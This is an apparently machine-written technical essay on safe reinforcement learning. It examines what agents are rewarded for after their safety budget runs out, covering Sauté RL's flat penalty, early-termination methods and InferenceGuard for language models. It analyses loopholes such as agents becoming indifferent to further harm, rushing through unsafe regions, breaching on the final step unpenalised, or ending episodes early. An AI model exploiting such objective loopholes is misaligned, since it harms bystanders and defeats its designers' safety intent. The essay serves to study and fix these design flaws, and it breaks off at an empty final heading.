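# What safe reinforcement-learning agents do after their safety budget runs out

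## Safety costs, budgets and an agent that sees what it has left

Reinforcement learning trains a learner, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some high-reward behaviour does harm, as when a delivery robot saves time by cutting close to pedestrians. Designers commonly assign a safety cost to each unsafe act, set a limit on the total for one episode (one run of the task, from start to finish), and train the agent to collect as much reward as it can within that limit.

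Some methods also show the agent its remaining allowance at every step, which gives it a reason to conserve the allowance while any is left. But an accident can use up the rest halfway through an episode, and the episode may continue. What the agent learns to do after that depends on what its training still rewards. It may have no reason to prefer less harm to more, it may earn more reward by doing more harm, or it may still lose reward for each further unit of harm.

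### Reward, cost and budget

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action in each state. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, often with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes each later step count a little less. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from state to state make up a Markov decision process (MDP), and solving one means finding the policy with the highest value. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Under mild conditions, the agent can then act optimally using only the present state, without a record of how it got there.

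A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds to an ordinary MDP a safety cost, which is a number of zero or more for each step, and a limit on that cost. The agent maximises reward only among the policies that respect the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) writes a CMDP as an MDP with a separate set of constraint terms. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) calls the limit the safety budget, denoted d.

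Designers track harm separately from reward because subtracting one from the other requires an exchange rate. A designer may have a fair idea of how many collisions are too many without having any idea how many deliveries a collision is worth. Lagrangian methods bring back an exchange rate as a multiplier that they adjust during training. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an everyday example of a cumulative limit, in which an electric car must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station.

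Safety costs are never negative, so careful driving later in the episode cannot lower the total. Once the total exceeds the budget d, it stays above d until the episode ends. Depletion is the moment the total first exceeds d, and the overspend is the amount by which the final total exceeds d.

### Four ways to state the limit

Episodes differ, because the world is partly random and policies often are too. "Stay within d" can therefore mean several things, and they part company over the bad episodes. Write C for the total safety cost of one episode:

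| Constraint | Condition | What it allows in a single bad episode |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The mean of C is at most d | An overspend, if cheaper episodes make up for it |
| CVaR (conditional value at risk) | The mean of C over the worst share of episodes, say the worst tenth, is at most d | An overspend, if the rest of that worst share is cheap enough to offset it |
| Chance | C exceeds d with probability at most δ | An overspend of any size, if such episodes are rare enough |
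| Almost-sure | C is at most d with probability one | No overspend |

Suppose the budget is 4 and a policy's episodes cost 2 with probability 90% and 20 with probability 10%. The mean cost is 3.8, so the policy meets the average constraint. It also meets a chance constraint with δ = 10%. It fails the CVaR constraint on the worst tenth of episodes, where the mean is 20, and it fails the almost-sure constraint. If the episodes that cost 20 become ten times rarer, the worst tenth contains one of them for every nine that cost 2. Its mean drops to 3.8, so the policy meets the CVaR constraint. It still fails the almost-sure constraint, and would fail it even if only one episode in a million cost 20.

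The average constraint is among the most popular of these, and Wachi and colleagues give a mathematical reason: expected total cost has the same form as expected total reward, so the same machinery can estimate both. CVaR needs an extra variable. In the formula that Sootla and colleagues use, the CVaR of C at level α is the smallest value, over all choices of a number ν, of

ν + (1/(1 − α)) × E[max(C − ν, 0)],

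where E is the mean over episodes. With α at 0.9 this comes to the mean of the worst tenth. (Conventions vary: *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses α for the size of the tail itself, and describes the constraint as a cap on expected loss in the worst α% of cases.)

Chance constraints have a property that matters a good deal here. One version, the joint chance constraint, limits the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode. That probability can never be larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a designer can enforce the chance constraint by capping the expected number at δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) for an unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) for a safe one. Over T+1 steps without discounting, the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, and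 its mean must not exceed zero. (The small negative charges are an accounting device for subtracting δ; the safety costs in a budget stay at zero or above.)

The implication holds in only one direction. A robot that enters the unsafe area in one episode out of a hundred, and stays there for fifty steps, meets a 1% chance constraint but averages half an unsafe step per episode. The constraint counts failed episodes, so the other forty-nine unsafe steps add nothing once the first has made the episode a failure.

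An almost-sure constraint has the same weakness once an episode has violated it, although it is meant to prevent every violation. Sootla and colleagues argue for it with the example of landing a plane, where a success probability of 0.99 may not be enough. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as stricter than the usual limit on expected cost. Wachi and colleagues note that policies trained under these stricter limits usually collect less reward.

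*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares average and almost-sure limits on damage in a problem with two actions. "Left" earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was, while "right" ends the episode. With an almost-sure limit of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with exactly 5 units of damage. With an average limit of c, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time, and its damage varies widely from episode to episode. When c is 5, that probability is 5/6, which implies that about a third of episodes do more than 5 units of damage and about 13% do more than 10. Both policies average 5 units, so an agent can satisfy an average constraint and still routinely exceed the limit in individual episodes.

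### Why the agent may need to see the remaining budget

The two-action problem also shows that an agent needs memory to do well under an almost-sure limit. Before the episode ends, the agent is always in the same state, so a policy that depends only on the state must use the same probabilities every time. If it goes left with any probability above zero, it will sometimes go left enough times in a row to break the limit. The only safe policy of that kind always goes right and earns nothing from "left". The better policy has to count how many times it has gone left.

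The remedy is to put the count into the state. Write z for the remaining budget. It starts at z(0) = d, and after each step

z(t+1) = (z(t) − cost) / γ_l,

where γ_l is the discount factor for safety cost. Without discounting γ_l is 1 and the rule is plain subtraction. With discounting, a unit of cost at a later step uses up less of the original budget, and a direct running total would need to know the time in order to apply the right discount. Dividing by γ_l at each step restates what is left in present terms, so one rule serves at every step. An unspent budget of 4 with γ_l at 0.99, for instance, reads as about 4.04 one step later. The division never changes the sign, so a z below zero stays below zero.

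The new z depends only on the old z and the latest cost, so the enlarged state (the original state plus z) is Markov again. Tracking z also turns a limit on a whole episode into a check the agent can make at each step. Wachi and colleagues prove that keeping the total cost within the budget is equivalent to never incurring more cost at any step than the budget that remains. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) use the undiscounted version to limit units of damage. They show that if any policy can meet the limit, some best policy needs only the state and the remaining budget.

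*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduces Simmer, a method for adjusting the budget during training. The paper gives a more visual example, in which a robot has to cross a hazardous area to reach its goal and incurs cost for every unit of time inside. Two routes, green and blue, both stay within the budget, and they cross partway. Suppose the budget is 4, the green route costs 3 before the crossing and 1 after it, and the blue route costs 1 before and 3 after. Each route costs 4 in total, but a robot that switches from green to blue at the crossing incurs a cost of 6, which exceeds the budget.

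At the crossing, both robots have the same position and the same view of the goal. A policy that receives only position cannot distinguish a robot with enough budget left for the blue exit from one without. The remaining budget z distinguishes them, because it is 1 for the robot that came by green and 3 for the robot that came by blue.

It is less clear whether the agent also needs z under an average constraint. Castellano and colleagues cite a classical result that policies based on the state alone are enough when the limit applies to an expected sum. The Simmer paper claims that adding z is often crucial in this case too. The two claims may concern different things, since the first is about which policies exist and the second draws on what training algorithms find. There is no such disagreement about almost-sure limits.

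The idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Sootla and colleagues trace it to control theory and to Daryin and Kurzhanski's *Nonlinear Control Synthesis Under Double Constraints* (2005). Daryin and Kurzhanski study a system with limits on both how hard the controller may push at any moment and the total effort it may use, such as a craft with limited fuel. They add the remaining resource k to the state, let it fall as the controller exerts effort, and require it to stay nonnegative. The control rule depends on time, position and k, and they set the control to zero when k is negative.

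That last condition suits fuel. A craft with an empty tank cannot fire its engine, and an electric car with a flat battery stops. A safety budget is different, because it exists only in the designer's accounts. A robot that has spent it has the same motors and the same charge as before, and can go on bumping into things. Physics does not settle what happens after depletion, so the training objective has to. (Sauté RL settles it by replacing the agent's reward with a fixed penalty.)

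### A robot with five steps to go

Suppose, for example, that a robot has a task of 10 steps. At each step it moves either carefully, for a reward of 1 and no safety cost, or fast, for a reward of 3 and a cost of 1. The budget is 4 and there is no discounting, so harm at the last step counts as much as harm at the first. (*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) also drops discounting from its chance-constrained problem, because future threats often matter as much as present ones.) If nothing goes wrong, the best plan within the budget is four fast steps and six careful ones, for a total reward of 18.

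The robot takes two fast steps and then two careful ones, which leaves z at 2. On the fifth step, also a careful one, somebody walks into its path and the robot bumps into them, at a cost of 3. Now z is −1, with five steps to go.

The robot can still choose between finishing carefully and finishing fast. Barring further accidents, five careful steps add no cost, so the episode ends with a total of 5, which is 1 over budget. Five fast steps bring the total to 10, which is 6 over budget. Under the original reward, the fast finish is worth 15 and the careful one 5. The almost-sure constraint does not distinguish between the two finishes, since both episodes have already broken it, and a chance constraint on the total counts each as one failure. In the average cost, the fast episode counts twice as much as the careful one, 10 against 5.

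What the robot learns to do depends on how much its objective falls when it incurs one more unit of safety cost, all else equal. Before the bump, the budget limit alone made the objective fall, even though nobody had set a penalty. With z at 2 and six steps left, losing one unit of budget to a scrape would have meant one fewer fast step later, and so 2 less reward. After the bump, there is no budget left to save, so further cost no longer reduces later reward in this way. It lowers the objective only if the design makes it do so by some other means.

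How large the penalty must be depends on whether the ordinary reward still counts. If it does, a fast step earns 2 more than a careful one, so the robot has a reason to be careful only if the penalty for each unit of cost is more than 2. With no penalty, the extra reward gives it an incentive to go fast and do more harm. If the design has switched the ordinary reward off, any penalty above zero favours the careful step, and with no penalty the robot is indifferent between adding nothing to the overspend and adding 5. We therefore need to know what each design rewards in those five steps.

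## The flat penalty in Sauté RL and why every later action is worth the same

In the last five steps of the robot example, an agent under Sauté RL receives the same penalty at every step, whether it finishes carefully or quickly. Sootla and colleagues chose that penalty to keep agents from exceeding the safety budget. Its effect on an agent that has already exceeded the budget is a by-product that follows directly from how the method removes the constraint.

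### Turning the limit into a penalty

The method works with a task cost, written c, instead of a reward. A task cost is a number of zero or more that is low when the agent does its job well, and the agent minimises the discounted total, with γ_c as the discount factor. It is separate from the safety cost. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the state s and the remaining budget z, and chooses an action a.
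2. The environment moves to its next state, and the safety cost of the action comes off the remaining budget.
3. The agent incurs its ordinary task cost if z is zero or more, and a constant n if z is below zero.

As a formula, the cost that the agent minimises is

c_n(s, z, a) = c(s, a) when z ≥ 0, and n when z < 0.

Sootla and colleagues first set the flat penalty, n, to infinity. If a policy then overspends in even one episode out of a billion, its average cost is infinite, so any policy with a finite average cost overspends with probability zero. Minimising the average cost therefore enforces the limit almost surely, without a separate constraint. Learning algorithms cannot average infinities, so in practice the designer picks a large finite n. They use 200 in a double-pendulum balancing task where ordinary task costs lie between 0 and 1.

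All of this happens outside the learning algorithm. The authors put the bookkeeping into a wrapper, a layer of code around the environment that adds z to what the agent observes and swaps in the penalty when the budget is gone. Any standard algorithm can then train on the wrapped environment without further changes. ("Sauté" stands for "safety augmented", and the authors speak of "sautéing" an algorithm.)

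The wrapper also divides each safety cost by the budget, so that z starts at 1. z stays between zero and one only until the budget runs out, although the authors say it always does. The robot's z is −0.25 after the bump, and would be −1.5 after five more fast steps. The agent can still observe how far it has exceeded the budget, but the penalty doesn't depend on the amount.

### What the three theorems cover

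Under Theorem 1, three problems have the same optimal policies when the environment is deterministic: the original constrained problem, a Lagrangian version whose multiplier can grow without limit, and the unconstrained problem with an infinite penalty.

Theorem 2 allows randomness again and makes n finite. Its first part establishes the Bellman equation, which states that the value of a state is the cost of the best action there plus the discounted value of the next state. Some optimal policy therefore needs only s and z, and algorithms that estimate values can search for it as usual. The second part shows that the lowest achievable cost rises steadily as n grows and converges to the lowest achievable cost under the infinite penalty. The theorem requires mild conditions, such as bounded task costs and transition probabilities that vary smoothly enough.

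Even though the costs converge, the policy for any particular n may still break the limit. Sootla and colleagues expect a large n to give a good approximation in many practical cases, but say that in some settings it may not. Suppose a robot can choose how fast to take its final corner. Accepting a probability p of exceeding the budget lowers its task cost by √p, and exceeding the budget adds n. The robot's expected saving is √p − np, which is largest at p = 1/(4n²). That is 0.25% when n is 10, and one in 40,000 when n is 100. Because this probability is above zero for every finite n, the best policy always violates the almost-sure constraint.

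By Theorem 3, if the infinite-penalty problem has an optimal policy with finite cost, that policy also solves the problem with the almost-sure constraint, meaning it is optimal among policies that stay within budget with probability one. This is because a policy with finite cost overspends with probability zero, and the two problems have the same objective for policies that never overspend.

The slides for the Sauté RL conference talk describe this as "a guarantee for safety almost surely". The guarantee depends on the finite-cost condition, which can fail in ordinary circumstances. A bump uses 3 of the robot's budget of 4. If there is any chance that people walk into the robot twice in one episode whatever it does, then even a robot that never goes fast will sometimes exceed the budget. Every policy then has infinite cost, and the theorem does not apply to any policy. Under the infinite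 penalty, a robot that creeps along and one that charges through a crowd have the same value from the first step. A finite n works better here because it still gives the robot a reason to keep overruns rare.

Even where the condition holds, Theorem 3 does not constrain what the agent does after a breach. A policy with finite cost reaches a negative z with probability zero, so the actions it specifies for those states do not affect its cost. A designer could replace those actions with any others, including the most harmful ones available, and the policy would remain optimal.

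### Why nothing the agent does makes a difference after depletion

Suppose z is below zero at some step t. Since safety costs are never negative, z stays below zero whatever the agent does, and the agent incurs n at every step. Its total from step t onwards is

n + γ_c n + γ_c² n + … = n/(1 − γ_c).

This expression does not depend on the policy. With n at 200 and γ_c at 0.99, the total is 20,000 whether the robot stops or rams everything within reach, so every policy is optimal from that point on.

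The Bellman equation gives the same result for each action. Every action incurs a penalty of n now and leads to a state with value n/(1 − γ_c), so all actions have the same value and minimizing over them gives the agent no reason to prefer one.

In an episode of fixed length without discounting, the total penalty is n times the number of steps left. If the penalty is 10 per step, the robot's last five steps come to −50 whether it finishes 1 unit over budget or 6. The table compares this with the robot's position before the budget runs out, assuming five steps to go, no accidents, and a penalty that already applies on the step that breaks the budget. The last column shows how much the agent's objective falls when it incurs one more unit of safety cost.

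| Remaining budget z | Best total reward from here | Marginal price of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 0 | 5 | 55 |
| −1 | −50 | 0 |
| −6 | −50 | 0 |

The unit that breaks the budget costs 55, and every unit after that is free.

This doesn't give the robot a reason to do harm, because the penalty has also replaced the ordinary reward, and the fast finish no longer earns the extra 10 that made it attractive. For the same reason, the robot has no reason to complete its delivery. This could matter a great deal in the plane-landing example, since a plane that has exceeded its safety budget halfway through the approach still has to land.

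The proof establishes what is optimal but doesn't determine what a trained agent will do. Learning algorithms make an action more likely when it turns out better than the alternatives, and after the budget runs out, no action does, apart from noise in the estimates. The agent's neural network still has to output an action in these states, and it probably carries over whatever it learned for states with a little budget left. A robot that learned to drive carefully in those states would then keep doing so, but if it learned something worse, training would not correct it.

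More experience of overspending would not help either. Sootla and colleagues train a single policy for many budgets by drawing the starting value of z at random, between 5 and 100 in one case. A designer could extend the range below zero so that the agent practises being over budget, but the agent would have nothing to learn because the penalty is the same at every step.

### When indifference becomes an incentive

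The proof assumes that the agent cannot change how long the penalty lasts, but in many tasks it can. Sootla and colleagues use navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. In these tasks, the episode ends when the robot reaches its goal, and the unsafe region lies close to the goal.

Suppose our robot is over budget and can reach a goal that ends the episode in two steps through the unsafe region or in five steps around it. With a penalty of 10 per step, the short route totals −20 and the long one −50. The robot is no longer indifferent, because its return is 30 higher if it goes through the unsafe region. If crashing also ended the episode, the robot would have a similar reason to crash.

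Setting the penalty to zero removes this incentive, because an agent that only stops receiving reward gains nothing by finishing early. The official Sauté RL implementation assumes by default that the lowest possible reward is zero, though it uses other values in some environments. The default assumption fails in a task that gives a reward of −1 for every step until a delivery is complete. An agent whose reward rises from −1 to 0 when its budget runs out is better off, so it should use up its budget as fast as it can.

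OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library with its own version of Sauté RL, has the user choose the reward given after the budget runs out and describes it as always zero or less. This does not rule out the problem, since zero is too high for a task with negative rewards. The user has to check that the penalty is at least as bad as the worst ordinary step.

### Large breaches and late ones

A finite n also distorts the agent's choices while it still has budget left, because the total penalty depends only on how many steps remain after the breach. A collision that takes z from 2 to −1 and one that takes it from 2 to −100 have the same consequences for the agent. If it must risk one of them and both are equally likely, it has no reason to prefer the smaller one.

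Timing, however, has a large effect. Suppose that at one step of the ten-step episode, a shortcut earns a reward of 3 instead of 1 but has probability p of causing a collision that exceeds the remaining budget. The robot is careful at every other step. If the shortcut comes on the first step, a collision leads to ten penalised steps, so taking the shortcut has the higher expected return only when p is below about 1.8%. On the last step, a collision leads to only one penalised step, and the threshold rises to about 15%. These thresholds are the same whether the collision scrapes a bumper or causes a serious injury.

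Together, the two effects can favor a larger breach when the agent cannot avoid one. The minimum cost-to-go is the smallest expected future safety cost that any policy can achieve from a given state. If no chance is involved and this cost is larger than z, the agent is certain to overspend, and its choices affect only when and by how much. Suppose the robot has six steps left and a remaining budget of 2. It can squeeze past an obstacle now, at a cost of 3, or carry on and hit a much worse one on the second-to-last step, at a cost of 20. Squeezing past brings six penalties, a total of −60. Carrying on brings four careful steps at a reward of 1 each and then two penalties, a total of −16. The robot therefore scores 44 higher by overspending by 18 than by overspending by 1.

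Discounting produces the same preference in tasks without a fixed end. With γ_c at 0.99, a breach 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as a breach now.

The penalty's effect also depends on whether it is based on the budget before or after the agent's latest action. In the formula above, the cost at step t depends on z(t), but the safety cost of the action at step t only shows up in z(t+1). In an endless task this hardly matters, because the penalty just arrives one step later. In an episode that ends, the last action's safety cost never affects the penalty. The robot could use its budget of 4 on four fast steps, take the last step fast as well, and collect 20 instead of 18. It would exceed its budget in every episode without ever incurring the penalty, even if the last action did 50 units of harm.

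The code listing in the appendix to Sauté RL follows a different order. The step function carries out the action, deducts the safety cost, and then shapes the reward, which suggests that the breaching step incurs the penalty too. OmniSafe does this explicitly, updating z and then substituting the penalty if the new value is zero or less. With this order, the agent can no longer breach on the last step without a penalty. The robot would receive −10 instead of 3 for a fast final step, so a careful step, worth 1, is clearly better. The penalty still doesn't depend on the size of the breach, and a late breach still incurs a much smaller total penalty than an early one.

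OmniSafe's cut-off also differs slightly from the published one. Sauté RL counts an agent with exactly zero budget left as within the limit, while OmniSafe counts it as over. The robot's best plan spends exactly 4, so under OmniSafe's cut-off, without discounting, the robot would have to take only three fast steps to stay within the limit.

### The case for a flat penalty

The most direct argument for holding the reward fixed after a violation comes from work on reward monitors. A reward monitor is a small automaton that follows the states of an episode and outputs a reward at each step. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) constructs monitors automatically from formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "eventually reach the goal" or "never enter this area". If the agent violates a safety requirement, the monitor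 outputs a fixed reward ζ ≤ 0 from the violation until the end of the episode.

Their reason is that an agent should not be able to get back to a positive return after an unsafe act. Their example is a self-driving car that runs a red light. If the car kept earning its usual reward afterwards, the time it saved might more than make up for a single penalty. With the reward clamped, the car has nothing more to gain, and the learning algorithm can trace the loss back to the decision to run the light.

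This is a good argument for a ceiling on later reward, but it does not show that every action must get the same reward. A monitor that output ζ for harmless steps and something lower for harmful ones would also keep the car from making up for its violation with later reward, and the car would still have a reason to stop at the next red light. Under the clamp, running a second red light does not lower its reward. A clamp at ζ = 0 also leaves the reward the car earned earlier intact, so a car that runs the last light on its route can still finish with a positive total.

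An all-or-nothing rule is a little surprising in this paper. Its main contribution is to replace monitors that treat a formula as true or false with monitors that measure how fully the agent satisfies it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adalat and Belardinelli argue that true-or-false monitors give agents too little feedback to learn from, and the same could be said of a constant output after a safety violation.

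Sauté RL's flat penalty can be justified differently. Like the almost-sure constraint itself, it treats small and large overspends the same. If the penalty grew with the overspend, the designer would have to decide how bad each further unit is, which is the kind of exchange rate that safety budgets are supposed to avoid. The penalty could also grow without bound, whereas Theorem 2 assumes bounded costs. The flat penalty adds only one setting, n. The talk slides by Sootla and colleagues list this among the method's advantages and describe the setting as fairly easy to tune.

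However, the exchange rate between reward and safety matters mainly before the budget runs out. After that, the agent can no longer earn the ordinary reward, so any added penalty for further unsafe behaviour, however small, would favour finishing carefully. The designer would not need to know the right size for it.

### The same penalty in language models

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) extends the Sauté construction and its flat penalty from robots to language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its system, InferenceGuard, leaves the model unchanged and selects among candidate continuations as the model generates text. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each new token is an action. A separate model assigns safety costs to partial responses, and the remaining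 budget follows the same rule as in Sauté RL. The task cost, which measures how unhelpful the response is, comes only at the end.

InferenceGuard generates several candidate blocks of text, scores them and continues from the best. A finished response's score is its task cost if any budget is left, and n otherwise. For an unfinished response, a small neural network predicts whether any budget will remain at the end and what the task cost will be. If the network does not predict a safe ending, the candidate's score is n.

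During training, this network learns only whether the final z is above zero. With a budget of 10, a response with a safety cost of 11 therefore gets the same score as one with a safety cost of 60. When every candidate is over budget, the search has no basis for choosing the mildest. If the search finds no safe candidate, Ji and colleagues' system rules out the tokens that appeared at the same positions in the failed candidates and samples again. This can work as long as a safe continuation exists, but none exists once the text so far has used up the budget.

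Sauté RL applies the penalty n at every step after the breach, so a later breach receives a smaller total penalty. InferenceGuard instead assigns n to the response as a whole, so overspending on the last token is penalized as much as overspending on the first. A large breach is still penalized no more than a small one.

Ji and colleagues come close to describing the indifference. They considered adding z to ARGS and RE-Control, two existing methods that choose one token at a time, and found it ineffective. They explain that z has no influence on such methods until it changes sign, after which the methods cannot recover.

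Their safety theorem, like Theorem 3, assumes that an optimal policy with finite cost exists. In tests on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a standard safety dataset, with a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept every response within budget when it steered Beaver-7B-v3, a model with prior safety training. With Alpaca-7B, which has none, it kept 91.04% within budget. For the remaining 9% or so, the size of the overspend matters to a user, but the score that selected those responses did not depend on it.

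Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, also steer a fixed language model during generation, but they combine reward and safety cost into one score. They weight the cost by a single multiplier of zero or more, which they estimate from a small set of examples. Whenever the multiplier is above zero, the less harmful of two equally helpful responses scores higher, even if both are far over the limit.

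## Ending the episode, or charging once, when the budget is spent

Under a flat penalty, the episode continues after the budget is spent, but nothing the agent does in the remaining steps affects its reward. A designer can instead end the episode at that point, or penalize the agent once for the breach and then return to the ordinary reward. Both options attach one fixed amount to the breach. If a robot goes over budget with five steps left, the first option removes those steps, while the second lets the robot earn the ordinary reward during them.

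### The early-terminated decision process

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) converts a CMDP into an ordinary decision problem, the early-terminated MDP (ET-MDP). The running total of safety cost, b, equals the budget d minus the remaining budget z. While b is at most d, the agent moves and earns reward as usual. Once b exceeds d, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave, and receives a termination reward r_e.

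Their Proposition 1 states that if r_e is low enough, the best policy in the ET-MDP is also the best policy in the original CMDP. A policy that stays within the limit earns the same reward in both problems because it never triggers termination. In the ET-MDP, a policy that breaks the limit earns its ordinary reward up to the breach, plus r_e, so the result holds when r_e is low enough that every such policy scores below the best compliant one.

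In the robot example, the best compliant plan earns 18. The best plan that breaks the budget waits until the last step and then goes fast, which earns 20 + r_e, so any r_e below −2 makes compliance the better choice. Such a small penalty is enough because a robot that breaks the budget earlier also loses all the reward it would have earned later.

The proof covers only deterministic environments. In a stochastic environment, a small risk of termination can be worth taking at any finite r_e, as in the cornering example for Sauté RL. The reward formula in the definition, as written, adds r_e at every step past the limit, which would make the ET-MDP the same as a flat penalty. The proof, however, adds r_e only once, and the published algorithm adds it once and then ends the episode.

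### Faster learning in a smaller part of the world

Termination saves training time because episodes are shorter and an agent that never explores forbidden states has less to learn. Sun and colleagues quantify the second effect for deterministic problems in which cost arises from entering a set of invalid states with no way out. They measure regret, the reward an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. Worst-case regret grows with the number of states, and termination merges all the invalid states into one. If 600 of 1,000 states are invalid, termination leaves 401 states, and the worst-case regret without it is at least 1,000/401, or about 2.5, times as large.

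The drawback of ending the episode is that the agent visits fewer states, which they call limited state visitation. In a square room bordered by lava, an agent that moves at random covers much less of the map if touching lava ends the episode. To help the agent generalise from so little experience, they add a small recurrent network that summarises its last few steps. In a maze with lava, their method succeeded in 10 of 10 trials on the easy version and 8 of 10 on the hard one, while a standard algorithm, TD3, succeeded in 2 of 10 on each.

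We can learn little from these results about agents that spend a budget. Three of the test tasks have one (25 units of cost per episode in one case), but for the main experiments Sun and colleagues set it to zero and ended the episode at the first unit of cost. On a car navigation task, this gave higher reward and lower cost than showing the agent its remaining budget and time. They also describe a case where training with zero budget fails. If the agent starts inside a ring of forbidden ground and must spend one unit to get out, it never learns what to do outside the ring.

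Termination can also prevent learning altogether. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot under more than 60 constraints, including limits on joint torques and foot forces. When any violation cut off all later reward, the robot earned nothing and never learned to walk. They suggest that an untrained robot is always violating some constraint, so it never gets any feedback.

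Constraints as Terminations (CaT) cuts off future reward with a probability δ that grows with the size of the violation. On average, this multiplies all later reward by 1 − δ. Most constraints are soft, with δ capped at 0.05 early in training and 0.25 at the end. The trained robot walked well and exceeded its torque limits only 0.5% of the time.

A soft violation shrinks all later rewards by the same factor, so it doesn't change which action is best. The robot has as much reason to avoid the next violation as the last one. When δ is 1, the factor is zero, so the robot no longer has this reason to avoid violations. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which applies CaT, treats some violations by the trained policy as an expected result of soft constraints.

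### The ideal policy and the robot that keeps running

Sun and colleagues think an agent doesn't need to learn what to do after a violation, because an ideal policy should never break the constraints. They compare the agent to people, who tend to stop as soon as they meet danger and rarely learn to behave safely in it.

The argument is sound if the environment is deterministic, the agent can stay within the limit from the start, and training finds the best policy. The agent then never reaches the states beyond the limit, and any training time spent on them is wasted. Any of these conditions can fail in a real system.

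An agent can exceed its safety budget in a single episode by chance, even if its policy meets the limit on average. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) note in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that, for random systems, designers can only guarantee safety up to some probability. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, the agent gathers apples among bombs, with an average limit of 0.1 bombs per game, which they explain as permission to hit one bomb every ten games. Any game with a bomb exceeds 0.1, so a policy can meet the average limit exactly and still go over it in one game out of ten.

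An agent may also face costs it has not learned about. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) assumes that every state offers at least one safe action, but still calls violations unavoidable for an agent that learns as it acts, because the agent doesn't know the costs in advance. A robot trained in a quiet warehouse and moved to a busy one has much the same problem, even if it has stopped learning.

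From some states, no policy can stay within the budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) defines, for each budget, the set of states from which some policy can keep the discounted future cost within that budget. In a deterministic problem, every policy that starts outside this set ends in termination, so r_e no longer separates good policies from bad ones. Suppose the robot has a budget of 4 and the only route to its destination costs at least 6. Training episodes stop at the fifth unit of cost, so the robot gets no feedback on whether the full journey would cost 6 or 60.

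Finally, the system may keep running after a breach. A simulator can reset the world, but a robot that has bumped into someone is still in the street. If stopping is safe and its operators switch it off, the agent doesn't need to learn what to do next. Otherwise, it has to act in a situation its training didn't cover.

An agent trained this way may still behave safely after it crosses the limit. The policies in Sun and colleagues' theory depend only on the state, not on b, so crossing the limit does not change what the policy observes. A robot that has learned to avoid all contact will probably keep avoiding people after its first bump, as long as its surroundings look familiar. It is less likely to stay safe if the breach takes it somewhere new, like the ground outside the ring. The same is true if it has learned to use its budget by going fast on certain stretches of its route, because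 it will go fast there even if an accident has already used up the budget.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an absorbing state, where the decision process ends, and virtual termination, where reward stops but the system keeps running. In the paper's algorithm for virtual termination, training continues to penalise departures from a reference policy after the reward has stopped. This gives the agent some direction, but whether it limits harm depends on the reference policy.

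### When ending the episode pays

Ending the episode deters an agent only if the agent would lose reward by it. In the earlier task that gives −1 for every step until the delivery is complete, a careful delivery that takes ten steps earns a total of −10. If the robot uses up its budget by ramming a shelf on the first step, it gets −1 + r_e, so ramming the shelf is the better choice whenever r_e is above −9.

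*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes a task that isolates this effect. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. It should stay if the reward is +1 per step and leave immediately if it is −1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reaches the same conclusion for idealised agents, which seek death if their rewards are negative and avoid it if they are positive.

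*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies termination that depends on accumulated cost. It describes avoiding termination as aligned with maximising reward, because an agent that survives longer can collect more. The two goals conflict when future rewards are negative.

The values that Sun and colleagues chose for r_e seem safe in this respect. In their maze, the agent loses 0.1 for each step it spends away from the goal, at most 3.2 over a 32-step episode, and they set r_e to −10. In their other tasks they used −1. That value could have caused trouble early in training in the maze, because an agent that had not yet found the goal would score −3.2 by wandering and −1.1 by stepping into the lava straight away. The best policy would still be to head for the goal, which gives a reward of 30 per step, but a learner might take longer to discover it. However, lower values of r_e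 made agents more conservative in their tests, with less safety cost and less reward.

Another fix is to give every ordinary step a positive reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trains a legged robot with CaT, adds a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and raises negative totals to zero. The bonus changes the task. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in their setting, adding a constant to the reward is equivalent to adding that constant times the probability of survival to the objective. This is useful if the designer wants the agent to survive, but if success also ends the episode, the bonus gives the agent a reason to delay success. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias, and its opposite termination bias.

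### A single charge that leaves later reward in place

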